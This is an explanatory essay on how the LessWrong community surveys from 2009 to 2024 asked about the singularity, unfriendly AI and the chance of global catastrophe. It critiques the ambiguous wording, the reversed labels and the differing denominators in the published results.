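# The LessWrong community survey's questions on the singularity and unfriendly AI

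## What the survey asks and how to read the answers

LessWrong is an online forum about how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, started it in 2009 after blogging for some years with the economist Robin Hanson on a site called Overcoming Bias. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counts both men among the community's founders. Well before the forum existed, Yudkowsky had helped set up the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with what a machine smarter than its makers might do. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists Less Wrong among the programs it had used to build a movement over twelve years. Many readers came to the forum for other reasons, though. According to Scott Alexander's *2012 Survey Results* (2012), 22% of that year's respondents had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry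 Potter fan fiction, and 8.4% had never heard of the Sequences, the long series of Yudkowsky's essays that is the forum's core reading.

LessWrong has surveyed its readers at irregular intervals since 2009. Alexander, who then posted as Yvain, ran every wave through 2014. Other volunteers took over with the *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), and the forum's index, *Surveys*, includes a 2023 census by a user called Screwtape. Anyone who sees the announcement can fill in the form, with or without an account, so the respondents are self-selected. About half of those in 2012 read the site but never wrote on it. Alexander also knew people who more or less centred their lives on the community and had still missed the survey, and he thought it had reached only a small part of the community.

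The answers to the AI questions depend a good deal on who takes the survey. In a comment under Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* (2011), a reader compared the answers of 822 respondents using a combined measure of attachment to the forum, based on karma (the score a member gets from other users' votes), time in the community, and how much of the Sequences they had read. The more attached respondents expected the singularity sooner, thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe, and more often picked AI as the likeliest disaster. A survey that draws more casual readers can therefore shift all of these figures even if nobody has changed their mind.

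### The singularity question

The singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the two extremes as "heaven-on-earth vs. paperclip-maximization", the second being a stock example of an AI that pursues a pointless goal at everyone's expense. The survey's question doesn't define the term, and respondents interpreted it differently. In 2009 Alexander asked whose version people accepted. Of the 114 with an opinion, 85 sided with Yudkowsky, who expected an AI to improve itself very fast, and 29 with Hanson, who expected slower change across the whole economy. One respondent in 2011 wondered whether the singularity was the moment when AI reached human level or something more gradual. Another thought the word nearly meaningless, because a horizon beyond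 which nobody can see the future recedes as one approaches it.

Human-level AI and the singularity are different events, so a predicted date for one does not apply to the other. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote the probability of a singularity within a hundred years as p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A), where A is human-level AI within that period, B is an intermediate step, and C is the singularity. Someone who assigns 80% to each factor gets a probability of about 51% for the singularity.

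The 2011 question was "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" Respondents were to give a year that they thought had "an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after" it, or leave the answer blank if they didn't think a Singularity would ever happen.

Readers noticed at once that "an even chance of before or after" was ambiguous. It could mean the conditional median year, which splits a person's expectations in half assuming the singularity happens at some time. Or it could mean the year by which the person thinks the singularity is 50% likely to have happened, with "never" counted as "after". One respondent pointed out that the literal wording fits the first reading better, but admitted to having answered on the second.

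The conditional median year and the overall 50% year can be far apart. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a singularity ever happening and puts half of that 60% before 2070. Their conditional median year is 2070, but their overall chance of a singularity by then is only 30%. They reach an overall 50% only when five sixths of the 60% has passed, which might be in 2120 or in 2400, depending on how far into the future they spread the remaining chance. In general, if p is the chance that a singularity ever happens, the overall 50% year comes when a fraction 1/(2p) of that chance has passed. For p = 90% the fraction is about 56%, and the two years will usually be close. For p = 40% the fraction would have to be 125%, which is impossible, so someone who gives that answer has a conditional median year but no overall 50% year.

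In 2011, one respondent who thought a singularity less than 50% likely answered conditionally, assuming it would happen, and wrote 2350. Another who also put it below 50% left the box empty. A third had no real view and would have skipped the question, but wrote a year anyway because a blank would have counted as a firm "never". It is hard to tell whether these differences made the published figure earlier or later. People who gave the year when their overall chance reached 50% gave later years than they would have given conditionally, which makes the figure later. People who left the box empty because their overall chance never reached 50% may also have had late conditional years, and omitting those makes the figure earlier.

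When Alexander asked for criticism of the 2012 draft, one reader suggested specifying the overall reading and letting people write in "never". Alexander promised a fix, but by another reader's account the 2012 survey specified the conditional reading instead. The 2016 text has the words "conditional on the Singularity occurring" after "Answer such that you think", and otherwise keeps the old sentence almost word for word. The advice on blanks also changed, to "If you think a singularity is so unlikely you don't even want to condition ..."

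The later question has one correct reading, but its answers don't show whether the respondent expects a singularity. Someone who thinks a singularity is 95% likely and someone who thinks it is 10% likely can both write 2070. Blank answers don't show this either. In 2016 only 1,233 of 3,083 respondents entered a year, and the rest cannot all have been sceptics. The *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* notes from earlier data that people answer fewer questions towards the end of the form and skip the tricky ones. It is also risky to compare answers from before and after the wording change, because the new wording alone could shift the typical answer.

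In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, surveyed people at its conference on machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, they were asked for the years by which they would assign a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance to human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, and they could answer "never". The 50% year is therefore conditional only on there being no such catastrophe. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Three years per person give some idea of how unsure each person is. LessWrong asks for only one, so the quartiles of its answers (the years below which a quarter and three quarters of the responses fall) measure how much people differ from each other. If everyone wrote 2070, both quartiles would be 2070, even if each person thought 2030 and 2200 entirely possible.

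The median, the answer below which half of the responses fall, is a better guide than the mean, which a few extreme answers can distort. In 2009 the mean year was 9,899 and the median fell in mid-2067. Alexander blamed the mean on one person who had insisted on 100,000 AD, but in a survey of 166 people one such answer would raise the mean by only about 600 years, or somewhat more if many left the question blank. Either there were other extreme answers or the write-up contains a mistake. Alexander called the mean "useless" in the *2011 Survey Results*. In 2016 the mean was about 81 quadrillion, apparently because somebody had typed a one followed by twenty zeros, while the median was 2080. Readers also worried that 2100, a year mentioned in other questions on the form, might have drawn answers towards it, and Alexander tested for this in 2011.

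### The disaster question

The second question is "Which disaster do you think is most likely to wipe out greater than 90 ..." Respondents choose one item from a list. This wording was in place by 2011 and was the same in 2012 and 2016. The 2009 survey seems to have had a similar question, since a reader of its raw data puzzled over a respondent who had named an asteroid strike as the worst risk. Alexander's write-up of that survey gives no tally of the answers.

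The 2012 list had eight options: engineered pandemic, natural pandemic, environmental collapse, unfriendly AI, nuclear war, economic or political collapse, nanotechnology and asteroid. By 2016 the list also included "other". Unfriendly AI is LessWrong's early term for a powerful AI whose goals are harmful to humanity, whether or not anyone intended harm.

People who vote for AI are ranking it as the most likely catastrophe, but their votes don't show how likely they think it is. If a hundred people each gave 7% to an engineered pandemic, 6% to AI, 4% to nuclear war and 3% to everything else together, they would all vote for the pandemic. AI would get no votes, although each of them gave it a 6% chance. If the first two numbers were swapped, AI would get all hundred votes, although its probability would have risen by only one point. Multiplying the overall risk, here about 20%, by AI's share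 of the vote would therefore put the risk from AI at 0% instead of 6% in the first case, and at 20% instead of 7% in the second.

One respondent in 2011 wanted a way to record that nuclear war and an engineered pandemic were both far likelier than the rest. The list of options also affects the results because it separates engineered pandemics from natural ones. A person who gives 4% to an engineered pandemic, 3% to a natural one and 6% to AI will choose AI, even though they think a pandemic of some sort is more likely.

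Respondents voted for the disaster they thought most likely, which may not be the one that worried them most. When unfriendly AI got 16.5% of the vote in 2011, one reader thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, given how many respondents had read most of the Sequences. Others replied that the question was only about likelihood, and that a person could think unfriendly AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times worse. The question's deadline also affects the vote, because someone who expects no powerful AI until 2150 has good reason to choose another disaster, however dangerous they think AI will be.

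Even as vote shares, the percentages need some care because the write-ups use different totals. The *2012 Survey Results* gives AI 13.5%, which is 160 votes out of roughly 1,185 respondents. About a hundred of those respondents chose none of the listed disasters, and AI's share among the 1,086 who did choose one was 14.7%. The 2016 percentages leave out the people who skipped the question.

### The survival question

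Only one of the three questions yields a probability of catastrophe, and it doesn't mention AI. The 2016 survey asked, "What is the probability that the human race will make it to 2100 without ..." Alexander's summaries of the 2009 and 2011 answers use nearly the same wording. The threshold is lower than extinction, since a disaster that killed 90% of seven billion people would leave 700 million alive. The question covers catastrophes from all causes, so the answers can't be used to separate the risk from AI from other risks.

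Respondents were supposed to write percentages, but some wrote decimals. In 2011 Alexander could not tell whether an entry of .01 meant 1% or a hundredth of 1%, and the spreadsheet also rounded everything to two decimal places. When most answers to a question are above 50, this has little effect on the median, though it can lower the mean.

The label is more misleading, because it names the catastrophe while the question asks for the probability of avoiding one. A respondent who writes 80 thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe. In 2011 the question was called "p(xrisk)", short for the probability of existential risk, and a reader asked whether it should be "p(NOT xrisk)", in case people in a hurry got it backwards. The following year another reader objected to "x-risk" because killing 90% of humanity need not end it, and suggested "global catastrophic risk". The later label, "P(Global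 catastrophic risk)", uses that term but is still reversed. Alexander labelled the line correctly in the *2012 Survey Results*, as "No catastrophic risk", but the reversed label was back on the form in 2023, and respondents were still complaining about it.

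## The surveys of 2009, 2011 and 2012

The first survey, in the spring of 2009, had 166 respondents. Their median estimate for the year of the singularity was 2067, and their median probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people was 80% (the mean was 73.1%). Alexander left out a few questions he didn't know how to analyse, and put the spreadsheet online so that others could try. The disaster question was probably one of them, since he published no tally for it. The respondent who named an asteroid strike as the worst risk gave humanity a 70% chance of surviving the century.

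The 2009 write-up calls the two accounts of the singularity Eliezer's and Robin's. Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated them on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, that claims its tools improve one another so fast that it will soon undercut everybody and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as momentous as the invention of brains. He thought AI could meet that standard, because a program that improves its own design also gets better at improving it, and one project might overtake the rest of the world in weeks or less. Hanson expected innovations to spread among many competing firms, so that the whole economy would speed up enormously without any one project getting far ahead. Of the 114 respondents with an opinion,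 three quarters preferred Yudkowsky's version. Alexander gave no separate median year for each camp, so the median of 2067 combines dates for two different events.

### The larger surveys

The 2011 survey ran for 33 days and drew 1,090 people. Their median year for the singularity was 2080, with quartiles of 2050 and 2150. Their median survival probability was again 80%, with quartiles of 50% and 90% and a mean of 67.6%. The 2012 survey ran for 23 days and drew 1,195 people. Their median survival probability was also 80%, with quartiles of 55% and 90% and a mean of 71.1%.

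The 2012 form also asked for the year of the singularity, but Alexander published no figure for it. A reader who analyzed the public data had to filter out answers such as 30, 1800 and 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer.

The median was 80% in all three surveys, but opinion may still have changed between them. Eighty is a round number that many people choose, and if enough respondents write exactly 80, the median can stay there while opinion shifts on either side of it. The answers were also fairly rough. In the comments on the *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* (2011), a mathematician admitted having no idea how to calculate any of the probabilities and writing down whatever number came to mind.

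The two larger surveys produced these votes on the likeliest disaster:

| Disaster | Votes in 2011 | Votes in 2012 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 272 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 |
| Asteroid | 46 | 43 |

In 2011 AI came within 14 votes of first place, a gap small enough to be chance. In 2012 it was third, 112 votes behind engineered pandemics, though it had lost only 20 votes while engineered pandemics had gained 78. Many of the voters were also different people. Alexander estimated in the *2012 Survey Results* that about 500 of that year's respondents had taken the 2011 survey, 400 had been around in 2011 without taking it, and 300 were new. So more than half of the 2011 voters were missing in 2012.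 About 75% of those who had written posts for the main section of the site had taken the earlier survey, against about 25% of those who only read. The totals can't show how many of the returning voters switched from AI to pandemics.

The reversed label on the survival question may have misled Alexander himself. In 2009 he found that people who thought alien life likelier were also more confident that humanity would reach 2100. He attributed this to the Great Filter, the idea that something stops almost all life from spreading through space. If nobody else is out there, whatever stopped them might stop us too. In the *2011 Survey Results* he wrote that people who believed in high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and that he had found the same thing in 2009, when he had actually found the opposite. Anyone who took the label "p(xrisk)" literally would have read a positive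 correlation with belief in aliens as pessimism about survival instead of optimism. If he made this mistake, he probably also reversed his other 2011 findings about people who believed in high existential risk, which were that they were more likely to believe in global warming and to think their own IQ was above average.

### The anchoring test

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. On the 2011 form, respondents saw the year 2100 in the question about catastrophe before they reached the one about the singularity. One reader saw a comment warning about this just before taking the survey, tried to think of 2090, 2110 and even 1776 instead, and entered 2100 anyway. Another gave a much earlier year than their past comments suggested. An anchor at 2100 can make estimates either earlier or later, but more than half of the answers were before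 2100, so the main worry was that it had made the median too late.

Alexander changed the order after 104 responses. He then used a t-test to check whether the average answers before and after the change differed by more than chance would explain. He found no significant difference, and the trend was "in the wrong direction".

With only 104 people in the first group, the test could have missed a large effect. If the answers had followed a bell curve with the quartiles of the 2011 survey, the standard deviation would have been about 74 years, and the difference between the averages of the 104 people and the other 986 would have had a standard error of nearly 8 years. To have a good chance of detecting an effect, the test would have needed a shift of about 20 years, which is more than the whole difference between the 2009 and 2011 medians. The real answers were much further from the average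 than a bell curve would predict. Some were enormous, and these strongly affect a t-test because it compares means. Alexander doesn't say whether he removed the extreme answers first. If he didn't, they could easily have hidden a shift of several decades.

He also didn't assign people to the two groups at random. The first group was the 104 people who responded fastest, and it probably included more regulars. Regulars tended to give earlier years, which would mask an anchor that pulled answers later and might even produce a trend in the wrong direction. People in the second group could also have seen 2100 in the discussion before they took the survey, whatever the order of the form. The test gives no good reason to think anchoring mattered, but it can't rule out an effect of ten or fifteen years.

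Anchoring is still a poor explanation for the later median in 2011. Alexander had tried to keep the structure of the 2009 survey, so the 2009 respondents had probably seen 2100 first too. Nine tenths of the 2011 respondents answered after he had changed the order. If the anchor led people to give later dates, it should have affected the 2009 answers more.

### From 2067 to 2080

Alexander wrote that the singularity had "gotten later since 2009". Some of the 13-year difference comes from the roughly two and a half years between the surveys, since people who always expected to wait another 58 years would have moved from 2067 to about 2070. Chance could account for much of the rest. The 2009 write-up gives no quartiles for the year, but if the answers were about as spread out as those of 2011, a sample of 166 would have a margin of error of roughly ten years either way.

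The respondents were also mostly different people. Even if everyone from 2009 had come back, they would have made up only 15% of the 2011 sample. The newer respondents seem to have been more casual readers, since the average time spent on the site fell from 31 minutes a day to 21. The analysis of 822 respondents in the comments on the 2011 results suggests that casual readers expect a later singularity.

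The reader who ran that analysis counted a relationship as an effect only if it had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, and labelled a few weaker ones as trends. The link between stronger ties and earlier singularity years was significant only after the reader trimmed the extreme answers. Respondents with stronger ties were also more likely to give a year, so the published median probably leans towards their views. For multiple-choice questions, including the one about disasters, the reader tested for an overall effect and then judged by eye which options differed.

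To check whether the views of the more attached were just those of early members who had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, the reader dropped time in the community from the combined measure and used only karma and the Sequences. A link with libertarian politics disappeared, but all the others held. The analysis can't show whether reading the Sequences changed people's minds or whether people who already agreed with Yudkowsky read more of him. It also gives no effect sizes, so we can't work out how many of the 13 years an influx of casual readers would explain.

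This explanation also has a problem. Casual readers were more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe, so having more of them take the survey should have raised the average survival probability, but it fell from 73.1% to 67.6%. People who wrote .8 when they meant 80% would lower the average, but they should also have lowered the average for global warming, which was similarly high and rose slightly.

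Alexander thought the results were surprisingly stable, since most were within one or two percentage points of those from 2009 even though the sample was more than six times as large. He took this as a sign that the survey was measuring prevailing opinion among rationalists (the community's name for itself) rather than the views of one random group. Nine of the eleven average probabilities he published in both years did move by about two points or less, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance that someone now living will reach the age of 1,000 both fell by more than five points. The answers about the long-term future were therefore among the least stable, and the stability of the others gives little reason to trust a comparison of singularity dates. Because nobody followed the same people from one survey to the next, the later median is weak evidence that anyone had changed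 their mind.

### What 16.5% for AI meant

In 2011, 16.5% of respondents chose AI, and the result started an argument about the community. The reader who thought it looked bad for the Singularity Institute pointed out that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. The reader suggested that the issue might be too hard for most people, that the institute might have explained it badly, or that the crowd might be right and the institute wrong. Someone replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would have taken that as a sign of groupthink.

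Another reader had expected LessWrong to overestimate the danger, since worry about AI was part of the reason the site existed. After seeing the results, this reader thought such a bias less likely but still possible, and saw almost no chance that the site underestimated the danger. This seems about right. A community that simply repeated its founder's concerns would probably have given AI more than a sixth of the vote, so the result is evidence against crude groupthink, though it doesn't rule out a milder influence. The more attached members chose AI more often, but they may have found the arguments convincing or picked up the opinions of the people around them.

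The case against the institute's message is weaker. One person pointed out that the Sequences don't necessarily claim that AI is the single worst risk, only a serious one, so a reader could accept everything in them and still vote for an engineered pandemic as the worst risk. Several people added that a friendly AI, meaning a powerful one with goals that are good for humanity, might be the best protection against all the other disasters. Someone asked why an unfriendly AI wouldn't be a major danger if a friendly one was powerful enough to save everybody. The answer was a hypothetical world in which other problems will kill everyone in 2100 unless a friendly AI comes first. People there might vote for the other problems and still think that only work on AI could save them.

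### Predicted dates and lifetimes

A different argument concerned the respondents' ages. According to the Maes-Garreau law, which the writer Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, people who look forward to a technology tend to predict that it will arrive just before they can expect to die. The median respondent in 2011 was 25. One reader used an actuarial table to estimate that a 25-year-old would live about another 50 years, which put the typical respondent's death at about 2061, 19 years before the median date for the singularity. The reader concluded that either people were counting on much longer lives or the law "may not be such a law".

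Others thought 50 years was too short, because educated people with good incomes live longer than average and medicine may improve. The first reader answered that life expectancy at 65 had risen by only six years in the twentieth century. A better objection was that the law might be about the longest life a person can reasonably hope for, not the average one. Someone who was 25 in 2011 and lives to 95 will die in about 2081, so a prediction of 2080 would fit the law almost perfectly. Because such a small change in the assumed lifespan can determine whether a prediction fits, the two medians are weak evidence for or against the law.

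A proper test of the law would compare each person's prediction with their age, to see whether older people expect a shorter wait. Alexander published no such comparison for the singularity, but he reported in 2011 that older respondents were less likely to believe in what he called transhumanist claims, such as radical life extension. That doesn't suggest that people grow more hopeful as they age.

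Better evidence comes from outside the survey. The Singularity Institute had commissioned a collection of AI predictions going back to the 1950s, and Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) identified 95 of its 257 entries as predictions of when AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses a modified version of the collection, gives a practically zero correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. These are predictions of AI, not of the singularity, and AI Impacts found that people who make them in public give earlier dates than similar people do in surveys. Still, if the law were true in general, the dataset should show a clear negative correlation.

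## The surveys of 2013, 2014 and 2016

The median year for the singularity was 2080 in 2011, 2090 in 2013 and 2014, and 2080 again in 2016. There was no survey in 2015. The median probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe stayed at 80% throughout. Alexander ran the 2013 and 2014 surveys with Ozy, another blogger, who did much of the statistical work. Each survey's results came out the following January, according to a list of past surveys in *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey*.

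| | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Respondents | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 |
| Answers to the singularity question | 1,195 | 1,177 | 1,233 |
| Median year | 2090 | 2090 | 2080 |
| Quartiles | 2060, 2150 | 2060, 2150 | not published |
| Answers to the survival question | 1,502 | 1,394 | 1,455 |
| Median survival probability | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean survival probability | 72.9% | 72.1% | 76.3% |
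| Votes for unfriendly AI | 233 | 244 | 271 |

The 2016 write-up doesn't include the number of answers to the singularity and survival questions, but dividing the published sum of the answers to each question by their mean gives 1,233 and 1,455 respectively.

In 2013 the raw mean year was about 167 billion, because some people had filled the answer box with nines. When Alexander removed past years and years with more than four digits, the mean fell to 2150, but the median moved by only one year, to 2089. In the *2014 Survey Results* (2015) he wrote that the mean depended almost entirely on which "stupid responses" he deleted, while the median practically never changed. Nobody filtered the 2016 answers, but on this evidence filtering would have moved the median by about a year rather than ten.

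The 2013 and 2014 results for the singularity, including the quartiles, are nearly identical. About half of the 2014 respondents had taken an earlier survey, so the two results are not independent. The 2014 sample was smaller, mainly because Alexander closed the survey after 27 days instead of 40. He estimated that with another 13 days the survey would have drawn about as many people as in 2013.

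### The diaspora survey

By 2016 many of LessWrong's regulars had moved to other sites, especially to Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. A user, Elo, announced the *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* as an attempt to learn the size and shape of this diaspora. A programmer known as JD had been planning a survey as market research for FortForecast, a new website for the same kind of reader. Elo suggested running the LessWrong survey instead, and JD's team hosted it and analysed the answers. They based it on Alexander's 2014 form. Alexander endorsed the project but admitted he had put off Elo's requests for help.

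Elo asked readers to pass the survey on to friends with looser ties to the site, and the organisers asked Alexander to share it with his blog's readers. Of the 1,950 people who answered a question about where they were active, 832 named Slate Star Codex, 353 named LessWrong itself and 350 named the rationalist community on Tumblr. About 85% of those who reported how often they commented on LessWrong hadn't commented in the past year. People who had never registered an account made up 54% of the sample, compared with about 36% in 2014.

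JD thought the doubled turnout fitted the idea that the community had scattered rather than shrunk. The community may have scattered, but the 2014 and 2016 totals cover different groups. Slate Star Codex readers had their own closely related form, the *SSC Survey* (2014). They didn't need to fill it in if they had already taken the LessWrong survey and marked there that they read the blog. Blog readers with no other tie to LessWrong therefore had a separate survey in 2014 but were invited to take the main one in 2016.

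Turnout more than doubled between 2014 and 2016, but the AI questions also gained few answers, with 56 more on the singularity and 61 more on survival. Many people had evidently given up on the form before reaching these questions. They don't seem to have avoided the singularity question in particular, since it received 84 answers for every 100 to the survival question in 2014 and 85 in 2016.

Some respondents deliberately left the singularity question blank. One commenter under the 2016 announcement had skipped everything about singularities because they thought the term was too poorly defined to discuss coherently, even for someone who accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion. JD later recommended that the next organiser add a definition, and also wanted blanks to stop counting as answers.

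If the newcomers resembled the casual readers of 2011, they should have been more optimistic about survival and expected a later singularity. The mean survival probability did rise by about four points from 2014, more than chance would explain. Some of that rise may come from cleaner data. JD had added a question about the chance of a fair coin landing heads, to catch people who didn't follow the instructions, and the average answer of 49.8 means that hardly anyone left in the data had written 0.5 instead of 50. But decimal answers also lower the average for global warming, and that rose by only 1.6 points.

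The singularity year moved the other way, from 2090 to 2080. Perhaps people really did come to expect the singularity sooner, by enough to outweigh the change in the sample. Or perhaps the newcomers weren't like the casual readers of 2011. Someone who had left LessWrong for Slate Star Codex might have absorbed most of the forum's ideas despite having no recent comments there.

The difference between the 2014 and 2016 medians could also be due to chance. If the 2016 answers were about as spread out as those of 2014, the margin of error for the difference is somewhere between five and ten years. People also like round years (the most common answer in 2016 was 2100), so the median tends to jump from one decade to the next when only a few answers change. JD commented that the median didn't seem to have changed much, and a stronger claim would be hard to support with these figures.

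### AI's share of the disaster vote

In the 2016 write-up, JD listed unfriendly AI as up one percentage point since 2014. Its share was 16.2% in 2014 and 17.2% in 2016, but the two percentages have different denominators. Alexander divided by all 1,503 respondents, including those who had skipped the question, while JD divided by the 1,577 people who had answered it. With all 3,083 respondents as the denominator, the 2016 figure would be 8.8%, and support would appear to have fallen by almost half.

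The same mismatch affects every disaster on the list. JD's changes for the eight named disasters add up to a gain of 5.7 points, which makes no sense for options that compete for the same votes. To compare the surveys properly, we can divide AI's votes by the votes for all eight disasters each time:

2014: 244 / (310 + 244 + 239 + 218 + 151 + 113 + 64 + 47) = 244 / 1,386 = 17.6%

2016: 271 / (355 + 326 + 271 + 252 + 136 + 120 + 64 + 18) = 271 / 1,542 = 17.6%

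So AI's share didn't rise at all. This method leaves out the 35 people who chose "other" in 2016, and also the write-in answers of 2014, which Alexander didn't count but which included Tumblr and friendly AI. Applying it to the *2011 Survey Results* and the surveys since then gives these figures:

| Wave | Votes for AI | Votes for all eight disasters | Published share | Recomputed share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
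| 2011 | 180 | 985 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 2012 | 160 | 1,086 | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| 2013 | 233 | 1,510 | 14.2% | 15.4% |
| 2014 | 244 | 1,386 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| 2016 | 271 | 1,542 | 17.2% | 17.6% |

The published percentage for AI rose with every survey from 2012 onwards and ended above its 2011 level. In the recomputed shares, the rise stops in 2014 and AI never returns to its 2011 level. The dip in 2012 may not reflect a change in opinion. If opinion had been the same in all five surveys and each had drawn a fresh random sample, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in twelve.

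The rise between 2013 and 2014 might also reflect who took part. Among respondents who said whether they had taken an earlier survey, the share who had done so rose from 45% to 56%. In 2011 the more attached members had picked AI more often, so AI should get more votes when more of the respondents are returning members, even if nobody had changed their mind.

JD noted that nuclear war had gained 4.8 points and wondered whether new respondents or the geopolitical situation was responsible. On the common denominator it still gained about four points, from 17.2% to 21.1%. Chance would usually produce a smaller change, though a large accidental change is more likely to appear somewhere when eight disasters are compared.

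Engineered pandemics came first in each of these surveys, and in the comments on the 2014 results a reader complained that the community had done almost nothing about them. Someone replied that the United States already spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anyone spent on AI risk, so a typical LessWrong reader could probably achieve little by adding to it. This is another reason not to treat the vote as a list of priorities. Others answered that readers could still donate money, or that better medical care in poor countries might stop diseases before they spread.

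### The misread correlations

In the 2013 data, Alexander noticed that people who believed in a cluster of ideas popular on LessWrong, such as cryonics and the possibility that we live in a simulation, seemed slightly less likely to believe in global catastrophic risk. He found the same pattern in 2014, when he described a group of beliefs that accompanied agreement with the Sequences, and he called the result weird both times.

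The correlation seemed odd only because the variable "P Global Catastrophic Risk" is labelled backwards. It records the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, so a negative correlation with it means more worry.

The strongest of these correlations in the *2014 Survey Results* was −0.174, with support, rated from 1 to 5, for the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Singularity Institute's name since 2013. Given how widely the answers varied, each extra point of support went with a survival probability about four percentage points lower. On average, people who gave the mission a 5 would put humanity's chances about 17 points below people who gave it a 1. Support for MIRI accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the answers, so people who gave the same rating still disagreed widely. A negative correlation is what you would expect for an organisation that by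 then was warning about the dangers of AI, and it agrees with the 2011 finding that more attached members were more pessimistic.

Several other results reverse in the same way. People who gave more money to MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, were more worried about catastrophe (−0.132), and so were people who thought someone alive today might reach the age of 1,000 (also −0.132). People who doubted a "great stagnation", a long slowdown in technological progress, were more likely to expect humanity to survive. In 2013 Alexander reported the opposite, that believers in catastrophic risk were less likely to believe in the stagnation, and he explained this mistaken result by suggesting that catastrophes depend on new inventions.

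Belief in man-made global warming correlated positively with the survival variable in both years (0.156 and 0.096), so people who believed in warming tended to be more confident that humanity would avoid a catastrophe. This result is surprising, but the reversed label made it look ordinary by suggesting that these people feared a catastrophe.

This last result may come from people who wrote decimals instead of percentages. Someone who enters .9 for warming and .8 for survival looks extremely sceptical about both, and a few such people are enough to create a positive correlation. A reader found a clear case of this in the 2014 results. Alexander had included ten trivia questions to test how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, and the worst scorers included people who had made this mistake. They had also given tiny probabilities to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics,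 apparently for the same reason. When the reader dropped the 30 lowest scorers, the relationship between good scores and belief in many worlds changed direction. This kind of error would tend to hide a negative correlation, so the link between supporting MIRI and worrying about catastrophe may be somewhat stronger than −0.174.

None of the commenters under the 2014 results pointed out the misreading, though they read carefully enough to notice that the write-up listed nobody as born in May, that one of the percentages for professions was wrong, and that some of the correlations with finger length were hard to reproduce. To catch the misreading, they would have had to check the wording of the question, and the label gave them no reason to.

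The singularity year appears only once in the list of 2014 correlations. People who thought supernatural events more likely gave later years, with a correlation of 0.131. The list goes down to about 0.1 and includes many correlations with age, but none between age and the singularity year, so that correlation was presumably weaker. This counts slightly against the Maes-Garreau law, under which older people should give earlier dates. But it is poor evidence, because a few people gave years centuries away, and such answers can easily hide a modest correlation.

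### The 2100 cutoff

The disaster question covers only the years before 2100, and many respondents expected the singularity later than that. In 2014 the median year given for the singularity was 2090 and the upper quartile was 2150, so between a quarter and half of the 1,177 people who gave a year put it after 2100.

Most of whatever danger these people saw in a singularity fell after 2100, so the question did not cover it. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a singularity ever happens, with a third of that chance falling before 2100, and that one singularity in five would kill most of humanity. They put the total risk from AI at 16%, but the risk before 2100 at only about 5%. If they also give nuclear war a 6% chance by 2100, they will choose nuclear war as their answer, although they think AI is much more likely to kill most of humanity eventually.

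Someone who expects a late singularity might still vote for AI. The same person would choose it if they gave every other disaster less than a 5% chance, and someone might also expect a deadly AI well before what they would call a singularity. But unless people also expect the other disasters to come late, the cutoff can only reduce AI's votes compared with a question that has no deadline. The published totals don't separate people who expected a singularity before 2100 from those who expected it later, so we can't tell from them how many votes AI lost.

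The survival question also covers a shorter period in each successive survey because the deadline gets closer. This effect was small through 2016. Someone who assumed the same risk every year and answered 80% in 2009 should have answered about 81% in 2016.

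## The surveys since 2017

The survey nearly died out after 2016. A user called namespace, who had posted the analyses of the 2016 answers, asked the forum for new questions in April 2017 and opened another survey that September, which about 300 people took. In October namespace posted "HOWTO: Screw Up The LessWrong Survey and Bring Great Shame To Your Family". LessWrong's index of surveys lists no results for the 2017 survey. In June 2020 another user, B Jacobs, ran a "demographics survey" that drew 61 people. B Jacobs published the results a month later, but later comparisons of the AI questions leave them out and have no data between 2016 and 2022.

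Screwtape, who organises meetups for readers of Alexander's blog, then revived the survey and has run every edition since. Screwtape doesn't work for LessWrong, and calls the survey unofficial because the site's administrators asked for that to be clear.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Respondents | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Answers to the singularity question | 135 | 397 | 201 |
| Median year | 2043 | 2040 | 2040 |
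| Quartiles | 2035, 2060 | 2033, 2060 | 2032, 2060 |
| Answers to the survival question | 161 | 493 | 236 |
| Median survival probability | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Quartiles | 30%, 88% | 30%, 80% | 35%, 90% |
| Mean survival probability | 59.2% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Votes for unfriendly AI | none reported | none reported | none reported |

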